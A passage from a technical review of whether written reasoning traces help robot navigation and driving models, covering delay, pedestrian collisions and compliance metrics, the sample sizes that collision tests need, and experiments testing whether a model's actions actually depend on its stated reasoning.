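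Learning from traces did not improve the silent policy in this study. A model that had never seen a trace succeeded in 50.0 per cent of tasks before reinforcement learning and 70.5 per cent after it, each time half a percentage point higher than the model trained with traces. Traces helped in *HiRO-Nav* only when the robot wrote them during the run, whereas in *Aux-Think* they helped when the robot learned from them but did not write any. The difference may come from the smaller share of training examples with traces, or from the map of object positions that the robot in *HiRO-Nav* gets as an extra input. Whatever the cause, traces do not always work mainly as a training signal.

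The map also makes the task easier than a real search because, in the main tests, it uses exact object positions from the simulator. When Zhao and colleagues built the map from estimated depths and detected objects instead, success fell from 81.0 to 72.0 per cent.

### Learned choices and very short traces

Wang and colleagues trained *VLingNav*, a seven-billion-parameter model, to begin every answer with a marker that means either "reason" or "don't reason", so it needs no threshold. This avoids computing an action and then discarding it, an inefficiency that Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their own method.

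The model learns when to reason from which training examples include reasoning traces. For general video training, Wang and colleagues included traces in one dataset of harder questions and left them out of two datasets of easier ones. A model trained this way could learn to recognise the style of the harder dataset instead of judging difficulty, and that would be little help in deciding when to reason while navigating a corridor.

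| Object-search test | SR after imitation | SR after practice in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| HM3D, version 1 | 70.6% | 79.1% |
| HM3D, version 2 | 76.4% | 83.0% |
| MP3D | 47.4% | 58.9% |

The final scores are the best in Wang and colleagues' comparison with earlier systems. But the gain from left to right comes from practice, with help from a planner when the robot got stuck. Before that practice, *VLingNav* scored lower than Uni-NaVid, a model that acts without written reasoning and reached 73.7 per cent on the first test. Comparisons between complete systems can't isolate the effect of choosing when to reason.

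*LightNav-0* avoids the choice by making the trace short enough to produce at every step. The four-billion-parameter model outputs two point tokens, then at most three more for the path. At about 4 milliseconds per token on a single graphics card, all five take about 20 milliseconds, plus the time to process the images. A trace of 330 tokens would take about 1.3 seconds at the same speed.

The model can also stop after the first path token and follow a coarser path. The Light Origins Team report the highest success rates among single-camera models in all ten of their simulated settings. This shows that a robot can navigate well with hardly any text, but the comparison is again between whole systems trained on different data.

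These trained policies all have three to eight billion parameters, which is small for a language model in 2026. Zhao and colleagues also tested larger general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 that had no navigation training. GPT-4o found the object in 8.0 per cent of tasks without reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason at every step, found it in 27.0 and 27.5 per cent. These scores reflect the lack of training more than the value of reasoning. A much larger model trained on good traces might reason well enough to benefit from doing so at every step, but it would also take longer to write each trace.

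### How far a person walks while the robot writes

Success rates in these simulators do not account for the effects of delay. R2R-CE contains no moving people, and the building stays the same however long the model takes. On a pavement, a robot and a pedestrian may approach each other at a walking pace of 1 metre per second each, so the gap between them shrinks by 2 metres for every second the model takes to decide.

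| Policy | Time per decision | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| SocialNav, no text while moving | 0.2 s | 0.4 m |
| *Aux-Think*, no text while moving | 1.25 s | 2.5 m |
| *Aux-Think*, reason-first | 30.62 s | 61 m |

The worst-case delay is twice as long, because someone may step out just after the camera has taken an image. The robot then finishes the decision based on that image before starting one that includes the person. Before the robot reacts, the gap between them can shrink by 5 metres at 1.25 seconds per decision, or by 0.8 metres at five decisions a second.

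Acting first largely solves this problem, because the robot can move as soon as it has the action and skip the explanation. For a driving decision with 3 action tokens and 130 reasoning tokens, Lin and colleagues calculate a speed-up of

$$\frac{130 + 3}{3} \approx 44$$

The real gain is smaller because the calculation omits image-processing time. A reason-first policy can't use this shortcut without losing the text its action depends on.

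Selective reasoning reduces the average delay much more than the longest delay. The token counts in *HiRO-Nav* suggest that the robot reasons at about 14 per cent of steps and generates about 74 tokens at each of them, including the discarded action. The average over all steps is only 13.5 tokens. At the speed of *LightNav-0*, generating 74 tokens would take 0.3 seconds, and the robot and the pedestrian would get 0.6 metres closer in that time. At the 0.09 seconds per token estimated for *Aux-Think*, it would take almost 7 seconds, and they would get 13 metres closer. These pauses come when the robot is least sure what to do.

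A robot could stop whenever it starts to write its reasoning, which halves the closing speed but may leave it standing in a doorway. It could also leave steering to a fast controller that keeps avoiding people while the model reasons, as Cai and colleagues describe. The robot would need that controller anyway, because entropy measures only how undecided the policy is. A robot that is 99 per cent sure it should go straight writes nothing, even if it has overlooked the person in front of it.

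## Effects on collisions and social rules

A robot can reach its goal more often and still collide with people or break social rules on the way. Few studies measure how reasoning traces affect a robot's behavior while it is moving. The most direct evidence comes from an ablation experiment in which Guo and colleagues trained SocialNav with and without the block of data that contains its reasoning traces.

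### Compliance with and without the cognitive data

Guo and colleagues named this block the Cognitive Activation Dataset, or cognitive data for short. They tested each version in closed loop on 180 simulated routes and measured its social behaviour with the distance compliance rate:

$$\mathrm{DCR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{d_i^{\text{permitted}}}{d_i^{\text{total}}}$$

As in SPL, $S_i$ is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. $d_i^{\text{total}}$ is the distance the robot travelled, and $d_i^{\text{permitted}}$ is the part of that distance on permitted ground. A robot that travels 95 of its 100 metres on the pavement scores 0.95 if it arrives and 0 if it doesn't. A higher rate can therefore mean that the robot keeps to the pavement better or only that it arrives more often. Dividing the rate by the success rate gives the average compliance within successful runs, which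 separates the two effects.

| Training | SR | Compliance | Compliance within successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no cognitive data | 82.2% | 69.8% | 84.9% |
| Imitation, with cognitive data | 84.4% | 78.2% | 92.7% |
| Reinforcement learning added, no cognitive data | 80.0% | 68.1% | 85.1% |
| Reinforcement learning added, with cognitive data | 86.1% | 82.5% | 95.8% |

The cognitive data raised compliance by 8.4 points, and most of this gain remains after the division. Robots that arrived had spent about 93 per cent of their distance on permitted ground, up from 85 per cent. The 2.2-point gain in success is much weaker evidence. It amounts to four runs out of 180 and has a standard error of almost four points, so it could easily be due to chance.

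The division also changes the result for reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning without the cognitive data made social behaviour worse, because compliance fell from 69.8 to 68.1 per cent. But compliance within successful runs stayed at about 85 per cent. The whole drop comes from four more failed runs, each of which counts as zero. With the cognitive data, reinforcement learning added about three points within successful runs. The results therefore still suggest that reinforcement learning works better with the cognitive data, but they don't suggest that using it without the data does harm.

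The benchmark has only nine scenes, two of them offices. Indoors, the annotation rules treat all ground without obstacles as permitted, so a robot that arrives in an office scores close to the maximum however it behaves. The gain must therefore come from the seven outdoor scenes, and one of them could account for most of it. If compliance rose from 30 to 100 per cent in one park with a lawn on the direct route, the average over all nine scenes would rise by almost eight points. Guo and colleagues don't publish results for each scene, so nobody else can check how much each one contributed.

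### Which part of the data helped

Traces make up only 27 per cent of the cognitive data. The rest is the 1.2 million images with permitted ground outlined and 1 million general questions about images. Guo and colleagues added all three at once, so the traces could account for all, some or none of the benefit.

The outlined images are the most likely cause. They teach the model to tell pavements and crossings from traffic lanes and lawns, and the benchmark measures how many metres the robot travels on each. A trace may also mention that the road is off limits, but it doesn't mark where the road begins. To measure what the traces contribute, a team would have to repeat the first training stage with the outlined images and general questions but without the traces.

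The cognitive data seems to give little protection by itself. When Guo and colleagues removed the clearance reward but kept all the cognitive data, in the experiment described earlier, compliance within successful runs was only about 72 per cent. It was 85 per cent in the version with the clearance reward but no cognitive data.

### Permitted ground is not conduct towards people

Compliance depends on the ground under the robot, not on the people around it. Three hypothetical runs of about 100 metres show what compliance leaves out.

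| What the robot does | Success | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on the pavement and bumps into two people | Yes | 100% |
| Crosses ten metres of lawn to let a wheelchair user pass | Yes | 90% |
| Stays on the pavement, keeps clear of everyone, and stops four metres short of the goal | No | 0% |

A run counts as a success with up to two collisions, so a robot that hits two people can still get the best score. Guo and colleagues don't publish collision counts, distances to pedestrians or figures on red lights, so their results don't show whether the robot became safer for pedestrians.

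Their scenes are also fairly quiet, with at most six pedestrians per 100 metres of path. Half of the routes are 20 metres long, so the robot would pass about one person on each. The pedestrians start within a metre of the path's edge and walk at about 1 metre per second. A robot in a busy shopping street has to deal with many more people at once.

In trials at a street crossing, in an office park and in a shopping mall, SocialNav succeeded in 51 of 60 runs. CityWalker, an earlier model trained on videos of people walking through cities, succeeded in 37. The results include only success counts, and no version of SocialNav without traces was tested in these trials. Even if the robot had touched nobody in all 60 runs, its true collision rate could be as high as 5 per cent.

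Guo and colleagues also ran an open-loop test on recordings of human-controlled movement, measuring the angle between the predicted and recorded directions at the worst of the five predicted steps. In crowds, the error was 8.9 degrees for a version trained only on real-robot paths and 7.6 degrees for the full system. In the close-encounter category, it fell from 9.8 to 8.9 degrees. Over five metres, a 0.9-degree difference moves the robot about 8 centimetres sideways. The full system was also trained with videos, simulated paths and reinforcement learning, so even this small gain can't be attributed to the traces.

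### Collisions with simulated pedestrians

*Think When It Matters* (Ahmadi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) reports the measures that SocialNav's tests lack. Its system, HUMA, normally uses Falcon, an existing policy trained by reinforcement learning that reacts quickly and generates no text. HUMA tracks the share of time that the nearest person has been more than a metre away. When that share falls below a threshold, a two-billion-parameter VLM takes over and plans the next eight movements.

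HUMA was tested in two sets of simulated buildings with moving people, Social-HM3D and Social-MP3D. The collision figure is the share of runs in which the robot hit at least one person, and the personal-space figure is the share of time steps in which it kept the required distance. NavThinker is another recent system that combines planning with reinforcement learning.

| System | SR, HM3D | Collisions, HM3D | Personal space, HM3D | SR, MP3D | Collisions, MP3D | Personal space, MP3D |
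|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 56.3% | 41.2% | 89.8% | 51.7% | 40.7% | 92.5% |
| NavThinker | 59.5% | 39.1% | 89.9% | 47.3% | 37.7% | 93.7% |
| HUMA | 62.1% | 34.5% | 92.3% | 70.4% | 20.8% | 93.0% |

HUMA had the fewest collisions on both Social-HM3D and Social-MP3D, and the difference on Social-MP3D is far too large to be due to chance. HUMA also stayed out of people's personal space more often than the other two methods on Social-HM3D, but NavThinker did so slightly more often on Social-MP3D.

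However, Ahmadi and colleagues took the figures for Falcon and NavThinker from earlier papers. HUMA's percentages on Social-HM3D are consistent with a test of 174 runs, but neither Falcon's nor NavThinker's can come from 174 runs. The systems were therefore probably tested on different sets of routes, and some sets may have been easier. Running Falcon alone on HUMA's routes would have solved this problem and shown what the VLM adds.

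The timing in the main test was also unrealistic, because the simulator paused during each VLM call. A call took about 2.4 seconds, and a real pedestrian walks more than two metres in that time. When Ahmadi and colleagues used more realistic timing on Social-HM3D, success fell to 56.9 per cent and collisions rose to 40.2 per cent. At those rates, HUMA does about as well as Falcon and hits people slightly more often than NavThinker.

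The main result comes from the best of five switching thresholds. The other four gave collision rates between 36.8 and 42.5 per cent. The highest rate came from the threshold that triggered the most VLM calls, about three times as many as the best one. Collision rates didn't rise or fall steadily across the thresholds, so chance probably explains part of the best result. Choosing a setting on the same runs used for the final score makes that score look better than it would on new runs.

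These results don't isolate the effect of written reasoning. Ahmadi and colleagues don't compare a VLM that reasons in text with the same VLM choosing actions directly. When the VLM takes over from Falcon, the robot also gets a different image format, a text description of the goal and a plan of eight movements instead of one. Any of these differences could change the collision rate.

Long plans can be risky because the VLM often handled the immediate encounter correctly, then filled the rest of its plan with "forward". A robot that follows such a plan may give way to one person and then run into the next. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest shorter plans and more frequent calls to the VLM, which would make the delay a bigger problem.

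### Agreement with people's answers

The remaining studies are open-loop and compare a model's answers with human ones.

*SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether VLMs understand scenes in which a robot moves through crowds. The researchers took 60 short scenes from recordings on a university campus, numbered the people in them and wrote 4,968 multiple-choice questions. At least five people answered the questions about each scene. A model's score on a question is the share of these people who chose the same answer as the model. Because people often disagree, always picking the most common human answer scores only 0.74 on average.

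In this study, chain of thought means that the model answers simple questions first, and its answers then become part of the prompt for harder ones. This is narrower than a free-form trace. For example, if the model has answered that a person stayed on the left and that the goal is on the right, it can more easily work out that the person isn't in the way.

| Model | Positions, without → with | Movement, without → with | Social questions, without → with |
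|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.58 → 0.56 | 0.53 → 0.51 | 0.35 → 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.56 → 0.55 | 0.48 → 0.46 | 0.58 → 0.63 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 0.35 → 0.35 | 0.58 → 0.58 | 0.38 → 0.48 |

Earlier answers helped all three models with social questions, such as whether the robot is avoiding someone, but didn't help with questions about positions or movement. Written steps may help a model combine facts but not see them, which would explain this result. If a model puts a person on the wrong side of the path, its later answers can build on that mistake.

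A simple set of rules applied to tracked positions scored 0.71 on the social questions, and the best VLM, o4-mini, scored 0.66. Many of the people in these scenes have no effect on the robot, so the average score is a poor guide to the encounters that matter. GPT-4o was reliable when it answered that the robot was "not considering" someone, and at least one human had given the same answer in 99 per cent of those cases. When it answered that the robot was "yielding to" someone, in 85 per cent of cases no human agreed, so a supervisor who read its account would often wrongly believe that the robot was giving way.

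Munje and colleagues then tested whether a description of the scene helps a VLM choose where the robot should go. The descriptions covered whether each person blocked the way and how the robot should respond. The model picked one of several points marked on the image, and the researchers counted how often it matched the point the human operator had gone to.

| Description in the prompt | o4-mini | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
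|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 37.2% | 34.4% |
| Random | 30.9% | 34.7% | 32.3% |
| The model's own | 39.0% | 41.1% | 37.2% |
| Most common human answers | 46.3% | 46.7% | 42.1% |

The models' own descriptions added three or four percentage points, and human descriptions added eight to ten. Random descriptions lowered the scores, so the content of the text mattered more than having some text in the prompt. The percentages are consistent with a test of 57 scenes repeated five times, in which case a three-point gain amounts to only about two scenes. The gain from human descriptions is more convincing, but a robot won't have five people's descriptions of each scene.

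MUSON's test is larger and includes the evaluators' collision judgements. The gain from training on traces, described earlier, was in agreement with the annotators' actions. Liu and colleagues don't give the collision figure for the model trained on actions alone, so their results don't show whether training on traces made the model's choices any safer.

A model can match the annotators' choices more often without causing fewer collisions. Among the ten models that Liu and colleagues trained with traces, one with two billion parameters chose the annotators' action in 69.0 per cent of images and another with seven billion did so in 75.2 per cent, but the evaluators judged that each would have caused collisions in about 6.5 per cent of images. Much of the difference in accuracy must come from images where several actions were safe.

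Xiao and Yamasaki tested an easier way to get reasoning, by adding "Explain your reasoning clearly" to the prompt. Their prompts also told the model to compete against humans, other AI systems or its past self. GPT-4o chose the right action more often with each of these three opponents when the prompt also asked for an explanation. The gain was two or three images out of 60 on SNEI and one to five out of 160 on the early version of MUSON.

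Results for small fine-tuned VLMs were less consistent. Across three models, two datasets and the three kinds of competition, asking for reasoning raised accuracy in nine comparisons, lowered it in six and made no difference in three. The largest gains came from a single model on MUSON. But the best score any model reached on MUSON with any prompt was 56.3 per cent. A policy that always moved forward would have scored 56.6 per cent if the test images had the same mix of actions as the full set of 800.

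### Good text with the wrong action

Developers often score the written reasoning by comparing it with the annotators' text. Liu and colleagues' results for MUSON don't support treating a high score as a sign of good decisions. The table lists four of their ten models, ordered by how closely each model's reasoning matched the annotators' text (1 means identical in meaning).

| Model | Similarity of reasoning | Correct actions | Correct on the 80 "Stop" images | Judged collisions |
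|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.750 | 57.8% | 11 | 8.9% |
| NVILA | 0.732 | 26.8% | 14 | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.713 | 77.7% | 50 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.536 | 66.3% | 54 | 7.6% |

InternVL3-8B wrote the reasoning most similar to the annotators', but in 69 of the 80 scenes where they had stopped, it kept going or turned. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the lowest text similarity score of the ten models and was the best at stopping. Across all ten, the correlation between text similarity and the share of correct actions is about −0.3. With so few models, this is not evidence of a real negative relationship, but it doesn't support using text similarity as a substitute for testing actions.

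One likely reason is that most of a trace describes things that don't decide the action. For example, the reference text might mention shops on both sides, a bench, two distant pedestrians and a child stepping out in front. The child is just one of these details, so a model that gets only the child wrong can still get a high similarity score, even though it will move forward when it should stop.

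Models also score higher when they write in the annotators' style. *E-SocialNav* (Xiao, Song and colleagues, 2026) used 60 test images to compare general-purpose models with small ones trained on SNEI.

| Model | Text similarity | Correct actions out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, no training on SNEI | 0.664 | 25 |
| GPT-4o, no training on SNEI | 0.672 | 27 |
| Social-LLaVA | 0.784 | 29 |
| E-SocialNav, trained to imitate the annotations | 0.780 | 26 |
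| E-SocialNav, after preference training | 0.814 | 33 |

Imitating the annotations brought E-SocialNav's text much closer to the references than GPT-4o's, but E-SocialNav chose one fewer correct action than GPT-4o. GPT-4o's text covered a fair amount of the reference content but also added a lot that wasn't there, which lowers the similarity score even if the additions are true.

Preference training worked better. For each image, Xiao and colleagues paired the annotators' answer to "What should the robot do?" with a wrong version of it. In one pair, the right answer was to stop and wait for a clear path, and the wrong one was to continue straight. Training then made the right answer more likely relative to the wrong one. This focuses training on the difference between two actions, whereas imitation trains the model to reproduce every word. The gain of seven images is promising, but a 60-image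 test is too small to rule out chance.

The scoring method can affect results as much as the choice of model. Xiao and Yamasaki also tested GPT-4o on 60 images from SNEI and found 55 per cent of its actions correct, compared with 45 per cent in the E-SocialNav study. They limited the model to six actions, which may explain much of the gap, though the two teams may also have used different test images. This 10-point gap is larger than most of the effects of reasoning in these studies.

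Ahmadi and colleagues found the same conflict between text and action when choosing training data for HUMA's VLM. They tested the model on MUSON images, using two measures of how well its text matched the references. The table shows the measure based on meaning.

| Training data | Correct actions | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 0.507 |
| SNEI | 85.0% | 0.580 |
| MUSON | 76.2% | 0.693 |
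| Both | 76.2% | 0.676 |

Training on MUSON gave the VLM the best text but made its actions worse than the untrained model's. Ahmadi and colleagues chose SNEI because their robot needed good actions more than good explanations. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that MUSON's traces raised accuracy and SNEI's lowered it. The two teams probably scored actions differently, since Ahmadi and colleagues' untrained two-billion-parameter VLM did better than the best trained model in the MUSON study.

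### How many runs a collision test needs

To find out whether traces reduce collisions, a team would train the same policy with and without them, let both versions drive, and count the runs in which the robot hits somebody. If the collision rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of runs that each version needs is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

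The value 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where there is none to 5 per cent, counting errors in both directions. The value 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose traces cut the collision rate from 10 to 5 per cent, which would be a large improvement:

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.09 + 0.0475)}{0.05^2} \approx 430$$

If traces halved the collision rate from 10 to 5 per cent, a test would need about 430 runs with traces and 430 without to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. SocialNav's benchmark has 180 runs per version. With that many, we would expect 18 collisions without traces and 9 with them, and the chance of a significant result would be only about 44 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance with 180 runs per version, traces would have to cut the rate from 10 to about 3 per cent.

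Small improvements are hard to detect even when collision rates are higher. With a starting rate of 40 per cent, close to that of Falcon and NavThinker, 174 runs per version would be enough to reliably detect only a fall of about 14 percentage points or more, to 26 per cent or below. HUMA's advantage on Social-HM3D is at most half that size.

A team can save runs by testing the versions with and without traces on the same routes with the same pedestrians. In the best case, where the version with traces avoids half of the collisions and causes no new ones, about 155 matched pairs are enough to detect the difference. If one version's collisions on a route are unrelated to the other's, matching saves no runs. The team would have to publish the result of each pair, because two overall percentages don't show how often the versions differed on the same route.

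Repeating runs in a few places has the opposite effect. Twenty runs in one park all share its narrow bridge, so they tell the team less than 20 runs in different places. Statisticians describe this with the correlation $\rho$ between runs in the same scene. With $m$ runs per scene, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 20 runs per scene, even a correlation of 0.05 gives a factor of 1.95, which raises the 430 runs to about 840. Some of this effect cancels out if both versions drive in the same scenes, but nine scenes are still a small sample for claims about streets in general.

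A robot fit for public use should hit people in far fewer than 10 per cent of its runs. If it collided once in 1,000 runs, showing that traces had halved the rate would take about 47,000 runs per version. Few teams could do that with real robots, so they need to use simulation or measure something more frequent, such as how often the robot comes within a metre of someone. But a robot that collides less may not keep its distance much more often. On Social-MP3D, HUMA's collision rate was about half of Falcon's, while the share of time steps in which it kept its distance was only 0.4 percentage points higher.

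## Testing whether the written reasoning changes the action

Even if a very large test found that training on traces halves a robot's collisions, it would not show whether the written reasoning affects the robot's actions. To test this, researchers change the text, or an input that the text should reflect, and measure how the action changes. So far they have done this mainly with driving models and robot arms. The results seem contradictory at first, because wrong text made one driving model's choices much worse but barely changed how another model drove.

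### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Suppose a delivery robot stops at a kerb and writes, "A cyclist is coming from the left, so I wait."

| Property | Question | What it would mean here |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Does the action change if the trace changes and everything else stays the same? | The robot sets off if an engineer changes the text to "The road is clear." |
| Need | Would the policy do worse without the text? | Without traces, the robot would pull out in front of cyclists more often. |
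| Truth | Does the text describe the scene correctly? | A cyclist really is coming from the left. |
| Faithfulness | Does the text state the considerations that produced the action? | The robot stopped because of the cyclist, not because it stops at every kerb. |

A trace can have some of these properties without the others. The hospital robot's sentence about the porter was true but not faithful. A policy can depend on text it doesn't need, if it could have learned to choose just as well from the image. A trace can also be faithful when the action doesn't depend on it. For example, an action-first policy might stop because its image shows a cyclist, then correctly give the cyclist as the reason.

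*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) separates functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the policy's decision process. In its human evaluation of a driving model, better reasoning did not consistently accompany better paths. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "faithfulness gap" more narrowly, for a mismatch between a written plan and the physical outcome of the robot's actions. A robot could close that gap by always carrying out its written plans and still give false reasons for them.

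### What each test can show

| Test | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train a policy without traces | Whether the policy needs them | The new policy has different weights, so the test doesn't show how the old one used its text |
| Blank out the trace before the action | Dependence | Blank text is unlike the training data and may cause errors by itself |
| Insert a trace from another scene | Dependence | The reasons and the conclusion change together |
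| Reverse only the conclusion | Dependence on the conclusion | A policy that copies the last words gives the same result as one that follows the argument |
| Alter an input that the trace should account for | Whether the text and the action respond to the same things | The altered input must still be realistic |
| Measure attention | Which parts of the input the computation draws on | Nothing changes, so the test can't establish a cause |

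To replace a trace, the researcher lets the policy write its text, stops it before it chooses an action, substitutes other text and lets it continue. The images and weights stay the same, so any change in the action beyond the policy's normal randomness comes from the new text. This works only if the policy takes the trace as input when it chooses the action, so researchers can't use it on action-first policies or on SocialNav.

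Attention is easier to measure but harder to interpret. When a language model generates a token, it mixes information from earlier tokens in proportions set by the attention weights. A large weight on the trace means the model drew information from it, but that information may not have affected the choice of action.

### Replacing the text in a driving model

Lin and colleagues tested the best-prepared of their reason-first driving models. For the car park task, they inserted the same trace into every test sample. The trace describes an exit sign pointing right and ends with the decision to turn right, but the image might show a left turn, or the car might be looking for a lift hall instead of the exit.

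They also tried a smaller change. After the model wrote its own trace, they reversed only the direction words in its decision, such as "left" and "right", before it answered.

| Text before the action | F1 for the direction | Average path error | Error at the last point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own trace | 72.14 | 1.83 m | 3.17 m |
| The same mismatched trace every time | 11.84 | 2.00 m | 3.48 m |
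| The model's own trace with direction words reversed | 16.80 | 1.88 m | 3.27 m |

The fall in F1 is strong evidence that the model's action depends on the written reasoning. The correct direction was still visible in the image, but the model rarely used the image to override the text.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the model follows the conclusion of its reasoning rather than merely matching words. Reversing the direction words can't establish this, because a model that merely copied would copy those same words. In their published example, the altered trace still mentions a lift sign pointing left, but its stated decision is now to turn right. A model that used the evidence in the trace would have had reason to answer "left". The low F1 suggests that the model usually gave the wrong direction instead, so the result fits copying at least as well as reasoning.

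Copying would also be easy to learn, because the original training traces end by stating the decision. The improved traces leave that statement out, so replacing their evidence would test whether the evidence alone can change the answer. Lin and colleagues report no such test.

Changing the trace had much less effect on the path. Replacing every path trace with a description of steering forward and right towards a silver SUV, whatever the car's real target, raised the average path error by only 17 centimetres, or 9 per cent, compared with the 84 per cent fall in F1. Reversing the direction words added 5 centimetres, although some traces had no direction words and so stayed the same. In one published example, the path bends right towards a parked car, and mirroring it would move its five points by about 1.5 metres on average.

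Path error measures dependence only indirectly, because it compares each path with the recorded one. If changing the text moved the path from the left of the recorded path to the right, the error could stay the same. A more direct measure would be the distance between the paths the model produced with the old text and with the new text.

### Measuring the contribution of text and image

Lin and colleagues also measured how much the trace and the image each raise the probability of the correct action. Below, $a^*$ is the correct action, $v$ the image, $q$ the instruction and $c$ the trace. A tilde marks a blanked input, with a black picture replacing the image or padding of the same length replacing the trace.

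$$C_{\text{image}} = \log p(a^* \mid v, q) - \log p(a^* \mid \tilde v, q)$$

$$C_{\text{trace}} = \log p(a^* \mid v, q, c) - \log p(a^* \mid v, q, \tilde c)$$

| Training | Order in use | Task | Image | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-first | Reasoning first | Direction | 0.25 | 1.81 |
| Reason-first | Reasoning first | Path | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Both orders | Reasoning first | Direction | 0.24 | 0.31 |
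| Both orders | Reasoning first | Path | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Action-first | Action first | Direction | 1.27 | 0 |
| Action-first | Action first | Path | 0.62 | 0 |

If these are natural logarithms, a value of 1.81 means the trace made the correct direction about six times as probable as padding did, while 0.09 means an increase of only 9 per cent. Action-first policies score zero by construction, because they write the trace after choosing the action.

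When the model trained on both orders reasoned first, its trace contribution for the direction was 0.31, or a factor of about 1.4, although its F1 was almost the same as the reason-first model's. Two policies can therefore write their reasoning at the same point and score equally well but depend on it to very different degrees, so developers have to measure dependence for each policy they train.

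The figures for the image's effect on the action may be too low for reason-first policies. These policies write their traces from the image, so the image can also affect the action through the text.

Attention would have been a misleading measure of the trace's influence here. The reason-first model directed 47.5 per cent of its attention to text it had already generated when it chose a direction, and 46.9 per cent when it produced a path. Yet the trace contributed 1.81 in one case and 0.09 in the other. Lin and colleagues warn that high attention need not mean high causal influence.

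### Training with and without traces in DriveMind

Song and colleagues used DriveMind to find out which inputs a driving model needs. Their models get images from eight cameras and a short text giving the car's current velocity, its positions and velocities over the past three seconds, and a point on its route. The models predict the car's positions and velocities over the next three seconds. Song and colleagues trained several versions of the same seven-billion-parameter VLM, leaving out different inputs, and tested each on about 2,800 scenarios. In the closed-loop test, the other road users did not react to the car.

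| Images | Traces | Text about the car | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Average path error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | All | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m | 2.15% |
| Yes | No | All | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m | 2.55% |
| No | No | All | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m | 2.45% |
| Yes | Yes | No history | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 m | 5.09% |
| Yes | Yes | Route only | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 m | 5.27% |
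| Yes | Yes | None | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m | 6.58% |

Leaving out the traces made no real difference to the planning scores. Collisions were 0.4 points lower with traces, but that is only about one standard error. Removing both the traces and the images also made no difference, but removing the text about the car lowered the open-loop score by 38 points.

One of the published examples shows how a model can predict a path without images. Over three seconds, the car's sideways velocity went from −1.27 metres per second to −0.85, −0.45 and then −0.10, rising by about 0.4 each second. At that rate, it would reach about 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1 over the next three seconds. The recorded values were 0.28, 0.63 and 0.87. This simple arithmetic gets close to them without using the lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and weather covered in the accompanying trace.

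This shortcut works even in scenes with people. In scenarios where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross, the blind model scored 90.8 in the open-loop test, compared with 90.1 for the model with images and traces. The closed-loop scores were also almost equal. A car that has already slowed down or stopped for someone often keeps waiting, so a model can infer the right action from the car's history without knowing why it slowed or stopped. These scores are therefore poor evidence that a model can detect a pedestrian who has just stepped out.

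Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan. The results support this fairly well for the models that get text about the car. But the researchers did not train a version of the same model with neither that text nor the traces, so traces might still help when the model can't use the text as a shortcut. The closest comparison is OmniDrive, another driving model, which they trained on separate tasks such as detection and planning instead of full traces. Without the text about the car, OmniDrive scored 57.32, slightly above the 54.56 of the model with traces, but it has a different design.

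They also tested whether the model relied on the text about the car because of how it had learned from traces. They trained the planning part on traces the model had written itself instead of GPT-4.1's. The model scored 91.64 in the open-loop test with the text about the car and 49.61 without it. Training on its own imperfect traces therefore did not make the model less reliant on that text.

### Changing DriveMind's traces and images at run time

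A policy trained with reasoning traces can depend on them even if it could have learned to act without them, so training another policy without traces can't rule out that dependence. Song and colleagues therefore also replaced parts of a trained model's input while it was running. In one test, they replaced the driving decision in the model's trace with an incompatible one from another scenario.

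| Change at run time | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images cropped, with noise added | 91.86 | 90.79 |
| Images from a contradictory scene | 92.36 | 92.27 |
| Driving decision in the trace replaced | 92.39 | 92.17 |

The open-loop score can stay the same when a path changes slightly, because each scenario passes or fails on wide limits, such as an average path error of 8 metres. But removing the car's history raised the average error by only 45 centimetres and lowered the score by almost 10 points. The fall of 0.17 points after the wrong decision therefore suggests that the decision rarely moved the path far. As with the Li Auto paths, the distance between the old and new paths would be a better measure.

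Song and colleagues replaced only the decision and left the descriptions of lanes, vehicles and people unchanged, so their result doesn't show whether the rest of the trace affects the path. Training without traces provides better evidence on this because it removes all the text.

The attention results are more ambiguous. In the last layer of a model that Song and colleagues had also trained with rewards, 19.4 per cent of the attention during planning went to the reasoning, 27.0 per cent to the text about the car and 1.8 per cent to the images. They take this as evidence that planning relies on the text about the car, but someone who saw only the 19.4 per cent could equally conclude that the reasoning matters.

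### Rewards did not make the text matter

Song and colleagues next tried GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, with 1,000 new examples. They rewarded accurate positions, accurate velocities and the correct format.

| Training | Text about the car | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 31.50 | 36.99 | 9.87% |
| Imitation with traces | Yes | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
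| Imitation with traces, then GRPO | Yes | 92.25 | 91.74 | 2.45% |
| GRPO only | Yes | 77.84 | 84.51 | 6.22% |
| GRPO only | No | 27.84 | 55.44 | 20.41% |

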